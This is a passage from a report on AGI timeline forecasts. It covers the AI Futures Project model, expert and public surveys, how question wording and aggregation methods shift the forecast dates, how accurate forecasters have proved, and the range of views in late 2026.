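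The AI Futures Project now trusts that model less, which is reasonable after such a surprise. But the runs that survive the filter come from the same model with unusual settings, so they are less trustworthy too. The group also tried keeping only runs with a speed-up of both 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. The dates moved later, because those two values imply slower growth than in most of the other surviving runs.

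The model's history is another reason for caution. In December 2025, the group lowered its estimate of AI's effect on research before full coding automation, which was the biggest reason its forecast dates moved later. Eleven months later, that effect looked much bigger than in the new model. The 2025 corrections fixed real errors but moved the forecast further from METR's estimate.

### What might be wrong with a date in 2027

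Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely endorsed METR's findings at first, but by 22 November he thought people were changing their forecasts too quickly.

One of his objections is that METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause of the acceleration, but not faster growth in computing power for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible company gives them more chips. Using a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, he calculates that doubling the growth rate of computing power for experiments would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. Some of the 1.7 might therefore come from buying chips, and a company cannot keep accelerating its chip purchases as easily as its software progress.

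Tadepalli also doubts the size of the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report. He calculates that if AI made every researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. His calculation treats one researcher working seven times as fast as equivalent to about 49 at normal speed, because the 49 would duplicate much of each other's work. OpenAI's median respondent would give up 40% of staff to keep the AI, which by the same reasoning implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. Overall progress would then be 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast, though he expects the true figure to be somewhat higher.

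These two objections mainly concern the date of the Superhuman AI Researcher. The most important objection for AGI concerns the next step, from research ability to general ability. METR measured progress in AI research, where companies have plenty of data and can test results quickly. Law, management or medicine may need data that an AI company has to collect slowly from the outside world. The AI Futures Project calls the link in its model between research ability and general ability "very rough".

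Suppose there is a 70% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027. If general ability follows within months, the chance of AGI by mid-2028 is close to 70%. If there is a 50% chance that other kinds of work delay general ability by several years, the chance of AGI by then falls to about 35%. The METR report should change the 70% estimate but barely affect the estimate of a delay, so two people who agree about Anthropic's acceleration can still disagree by years about when AGI will arrive.

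The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The group was vague about this until August 2026, when it announced that its dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. In November it urged companies to pause or slow development, which would make its forecasts inapplicable. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance of AGI before 2028 without a slowdown, and a 30% chance of a slowdown that rules it out, the overall chance is 35%.

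### One company standing in for the field

None of these models has an input for the number of projects. Cotra's model estimates when someone will be able to afford a large enough training run. The METR trend follows the best public AI model, whoever made it. The AI Futures Model uses the chips and staff of the leading company, so another project affects its forecast only if it changes those numbers, for example by taking chips from the leader or selling chips to it.

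This simplification is reasonable if one company is well ahead and progress comes steadily from scale, but less so when several companies are close together. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he didn't expect any company to have as large a lead as the fictional leader in *AI 2027*. Tadepalli points out that Google DeepMind's newest Gemini models have largely closed the public gap with OpenAI and Anthropic, though the company's figures on research automation look closer to OpenAI's than to Anthropic's.

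The size of the error depends on how much of the uncertainty the companies share. Suppose the model gives the leader and two equally advanced rivals an average wait of 24 months each. If luck shifts each company's date independently, with a standard deviation of three months, the first of the three succeeds after about 21.5 months on average. With a standard deviation of a year, that average falls to about 14 months.

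Three months is probably closer to the truth for companies that scale up similar language models. Most of the spread in the AI Futures Model's forecasts comes from factors that are the same for every company, such as how quickly ideas get harder to find. A forecaster could account for this by running the model once per company, with the same values for the shared factors and independent random variation for each company, and recording the earliest date.

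That would still leave out projects with a different approach. The model extends the progress of current methods, so none of its runs include language models stalling and a neolab's idea replacing them. Lifland's 10% chance of no Automated Coder before October 2070 allows for such futures, but the model can't be used to estimate how much sooner the stall would end if more projects were looking for the new idea.

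## The record of experts and forecasters

Most published dates for AGI come from judgement rather than a model. A researcher or an experienced forecaster weighs the evidence informally and names a date or a probability. People have made such forecasts for more than seventy years, so their record can be checked.

### Early predictions

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that by about 2000, an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of telling a computer from a person after five minutes of typed conversation. The wiki page *Timeline of AI timelines* lists two more forecasts, both from 1965. Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The statistician I. J. Good expected an "ultraintelligent" machine by 2000.

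Simon's forecast was wrong. Turing predicted a much narrower milestone, which language models reached about 25 years late. Good's forecast is harder to grade, because he said only that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to be built in the twentieth century. If he meant 55%, he should expect forecasts like this to be wrong 45% of the time. A single miss can't show that someone judged the odds badly, so a fair test needs many forecasts.

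Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 257 predictions about AI for their 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*. Ninety-five of them gave a date for human-level AI, and more than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts, and like predictions that had already failed. They weren't surprised, since people learn to judge well when they get quick and frequent feedback, and nobody forecasting human-level AI had received any.

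Armstrong and Sotala's paper is weaker evidence against experts than its conclusion suggests. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later pointed out a mistake in its charts that had made the groups look more alike than they were. Also, only predictions that named early dates could have failed already, so the failed ones were bound to have short horizons. And because AGI had not yet arrived, Armstrong and Sotala could compare predictions only with each other, which doesn't show who was more accurate.

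The typical gap between the date of a forecast and the predicted arrival has not changed much. In 2023, the survey by Grace and colleagues produced a median of 2047, which was 24 years away. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a conditional median of 2050, also 24 years away.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys avoid relying on a few famous experts. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 on when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was a 50% chance by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

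In March 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when superintelligence would arrive, and 80 replied. None expected it within ten years, which was correct. But 92.5% thought it was more than 25 years away or would never come, which now looks much less likely to be right.

AI Impacts began the most careful series of surveys in 2016. The questions are nearly the same each time, so the results can show how opinion has changed. The table gives the dates by which the combined forecasts reach a 50% probability, with separate dates for machines that can do every task and machines that can do every occupation.

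| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | Late 2130s |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

For the 2023 survey, the team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 15% took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI would not be especially likely to reply. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were a little less likely to answer. They also expected machines to manage every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

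The forecast date for AI that can do every task barely moved in the six years to 2022, then came forward by 13 years in about one year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 survey and the next one, which surely explains some of the change. But Grace and colleagues also asked about 32 narrower abilities in both surveys, and those dates came forward by only one year on average, with eleven of them moving later. Respondents seem to have changed their general impression of AI much more than their estimates of when it would gain specific abilities.

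The forecast date for automating every occupation is even less stable. It shifted later by almost thirty years between the first two surveys, then earlier by 48 years between the next two. Nothing that happened in AI between 2016 and 2022 was a good reason to expect full automation decades later than before.

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey, of more than 1,000 researchers, in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. On the question about a famous unsolved mathematical problem, the median forecast was about 2054, which proved badly wrong. A year earlier the combined forecast had been 27 years, or about 2050, so a year of rapid progress in AI had not brought the expected date any closer.

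#### How the wording changes the date

In these surveys, half of the respondents give the years by which they think a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The others give the probability that it will be reached within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. The two forms should produce the same forecast, because the answers to both are points on the same curve.

In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers' forecasts depended on how the question was asked. Those asked to name years reached a 50% chance of machines doing every task after 17 years, or about 2040. Those asked for probabilities reached it after 34 years, or about 2057. The survey software assigned the two forms of the question at random, so differences between the respondents can't explain the gap. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally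 to get the published forecast of 2047. The 17-year gap between the two forms is larger than the change in the published forecast from 2022 to 2023.

#### How the arithmetic changes the date

Each respondent gives only three points, so an analyst has to choose a curve to fit through them and a way to combine the respondents' curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tests how much these choices matter.

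The type of curve makes little difference to the combined result, but it can badly distort individual forecasts. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, which the original method turned into 99.98%.

The method of combining the curves matters much more. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 2%, 10% and 90%. The mean is 34%, the median is 10%, and the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of 21%. A confident minority can strongly influence the mean, while the median is unaffected by how far the extreme answers are from the middle.

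Grace and colleagues used the mean and reported tasks and occupations separately. Adamczewski prefers to merge the two questions and take the median.

| Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The 2110 for occupations comes from Adamczewski's own calculation and differs slightly from the published 2116.)

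The same answers can produce a headline year of 2047, 2073 or 2110. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean, and cares more about showing how much the experts disagree. A quarter of them put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. Few hold a view close to the combined one. For someone deciding how soon to prepare, the 20% chance by 2031 in the first row is more useful than any of the medians, but it no longer appears if we take the median of both questions.

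### Panels and markets

AI researchers know the technology, but most have no practice at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore also surveys "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting mostly geopolitical events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's monthly surveys, which also include computer scientists, economists and members of the public.

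In the spring of 2026, the conditional median for AGI was 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts. The question was when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, so both dates include any time the panel takes to be convinced. The main text of *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares AI with a 90th-percentile professional, while a footnote refers to "top human performance", so the definition of AGI is not quite settled either.

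The panel's near-term answers are easier to check. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest task that AI could complete with 80% reliability, by METR's measure, took a person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling every seven months, the same as METR's original estimate. The faster pace in METR's January update would have given nearly six hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

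The experts also expected eight-hour tasks to arrive in 2030, while the superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. The experts' forecasts of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and eight hours in 2030 imply that the doubling time would lengthen from seven months to well over two years. The two medians may come from different people, so it's possible that no individual expert believed exactly this, but they suggest that the panel expected a sharp slowdown, and the data showed little sign of one.

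The public used to expect faster progress than experts did. When the computer scientist Toby Walsh surveyed 849 people in 2017, non-experts gave a 90% chance that computers would do human jobs as well as people by 2060. AI experts gave the same chance only for 2109. The non-experts were readers of an article about AI, so they may have been unusually enthusiastic.

Panels are sensitive to wording too. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post, criticises how the institute worded and presented a question about slow and rapid AI progress. It adds that in a 2023 survey by the same institute, changing the wording altered people's estimates of an existential risk 750,000-fold. Estimates of AGI dates are unlikely to shift that much, but practice at forecasting clearly doesn't remove the problem.

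Markets and forecasting websites update every day, so they should react faster than surveys. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues found that prediction markets had central estimates in the 2030s, more than a decade before the expert panel's. Part of that gap comes from differences in the questions. On Metaculus, a site that combines its users' forecasts, the best-known AGI question requires a system to pass a long conversation test, do well on exams and programming problems, and assemble a model car from its instructions. The exams are much easier than outperforming professionals in every office job, so a system could pass the test without meeting this report's definition of AGI. Software that did meet the definition could still fail, because assembling the car requires a robot.

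### Who was too slow, and by how much

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. The outcomes below all exceeded the forecasts, and several also came early.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Task length at 80% success | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in spring 2026 |
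| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it too, but by less. Some forecasts were too high, and Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may also prove too high.

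Todd gives two reasons for having forecast slower progress than occurred. The first is that AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether that would last, so Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. The second is that Todd read benchmark scores as if every percentage point were equally hard to gain. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, adding two points every six months gives a forecast of 10% eighteen months later, while doubling the score every six months gives 32%.

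#### Why company leaders came closest

According to Todd, the heads of AI companies were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. What they predicted would happen in six months tended to happen in six to eighteen months.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) applies a stricter standard and reaches a much harsher verdict. By September, it had settled five well-known predictions, and four had missed. Three of the misses came from company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI had said AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk had said AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

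These verdicts are compatible because the ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a failure, while Todd considers how far off the date was. For planning, a forecast a year too early is much better than one a decade too late. But the ledger covers only a few of the boldest claims, and Todd judges the leaders in summary, without figures like those for the panel.

Company leaders had an advantage in forecasting because they see models months before the public does and decide how much to spend on the next ones. They also have reasons to promise fast progress, since they need to raise money and recruit staff. Someone who always predicts rapid progress will look wise whenever progress is rapid, and 18 months is too short a period to tell that apart from good judgement. Musk's record suggests optimism. In November 2023 he gave AI three years to surpass the smartest human. That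 deadline has now passed, and this forecast was also wrong unless we count only areas such as mathematics.

#### What the scores can tell us about AGI

The accuracy of people's benchmark forecasts seems to be little help in judging who is right about AGI. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey about the coming year's AI progress, which 421 people answered between November 2024 and January 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that respondents who expected AGI soon scored about as well as those who expected it much later. Two people can agree about next year's test scores but disagree about how much will remain to be done after AI has passed the tests.

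The absence of AGI so far can't settle which forecasters are right either. If one forecaster's median is five years away and another's is 25, and both assume a constant hazard rate, the first gives an 81% chance of no AGI in the next 18 months and the second gives 96%. Someone who trusted them equally at the start would still give the first forecaster a 46% chance of being right after 18 months without AGI.

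Todd's comparisons are also less independent than they look. Mathematics, programming and METR's tasks all have answers that a computer can check, and they all improved for much the same reasons, so they shouldn't be counted as three separate surprises. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect by now on employment or GDP, the measures closest to the economic meaning of AGI.

The record is a good reason to distrust a forecast that relies on an imminent slowdown in AI progress on tests. It justifies a smaller change in the estimated time between passing such tests and doing nearly all intellectual work.

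### The range of views in late 2026

The earliest dates come from people close to the leading companies. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) noted that by April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. They define it somewhat differently. OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, prefers the term "powerful AI", which his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields.

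In the autumn of 2026, more people came to expect superintelligence soon. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported on 19 November that some experts thought it could arrive as soon as 2027, because AI was speeding up research. Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who has interviewed many of the field's leading researchers, had put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics.

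Ege Erdil, a researcher who has long argued for later dates, gave a median of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published on 27 November. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Erdil argued that AI research needs experiments and data as well as intelligence, so adding AI researchers would speed it up much less than others expect.

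Academics and company researchers were divided along similar lines a year earlier. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Both groups agreed that AI might come to improve itself, but the academics were more sceptical that this would lead to explosive growth. The company researchers may know more, or people who expect explosive growth may be more likely to join those companies.

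#### Disagreements about words

Some of these differences would disappear if everyone used the same definition. If Erdil's full automation includes physical work, his 2040 date also depends on progress in robotics, and he could expect software that does nearly all intellectual work well before then. Patel, who gives 2030, and Erdil therefore probably differ by less than ten years on when AGI software will arrive.

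In October 2026 the State of AI Report ended its list of nine predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that this prediction has no definition. The report grades its predictions each year, and it counted two of the previous ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. Before its authors can grade "AGI 2027" next autumn, they will have to decide what they meant by it.

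#### Disagreements about facts

Definitions can't explain all the differences. Patel's milestone, matching the best experts in every field, is in most respects harder to reach than the Forecasting Research Institute's, yet Patel's date is twenty years earlier than the experts' median. The institute's limit on cost and its wait for the panel to agree might account for a few of those years. Some experts may also have changed their minds since May, because they answered before the results in mathematics and METR's report on Anthropic. The rest is disagreement about how fast AI will improve outside mathematics and programming.

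Erdil and the AI Futures Project have forecast nearly the same event, so their numbers are easier to compare. In November Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The AI Futures Project gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a higher chance, 35–65%, even though its deadline is a year earlier. Erdil still takes the possibility seriously, and his forecast spans a much wider range of dates than the 2040 median alone suggests.

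The next two years should help show which view is more accurate. If AI matches the best AI researchers by the end of 2028 and general ability follows within months, Patel will have been about right. Erdil's view will gain support if the companies have automated most of their coding by then but are still waiting for experiments to finish, and if AI is improving much more slowly at management or medicine than at mathematics.
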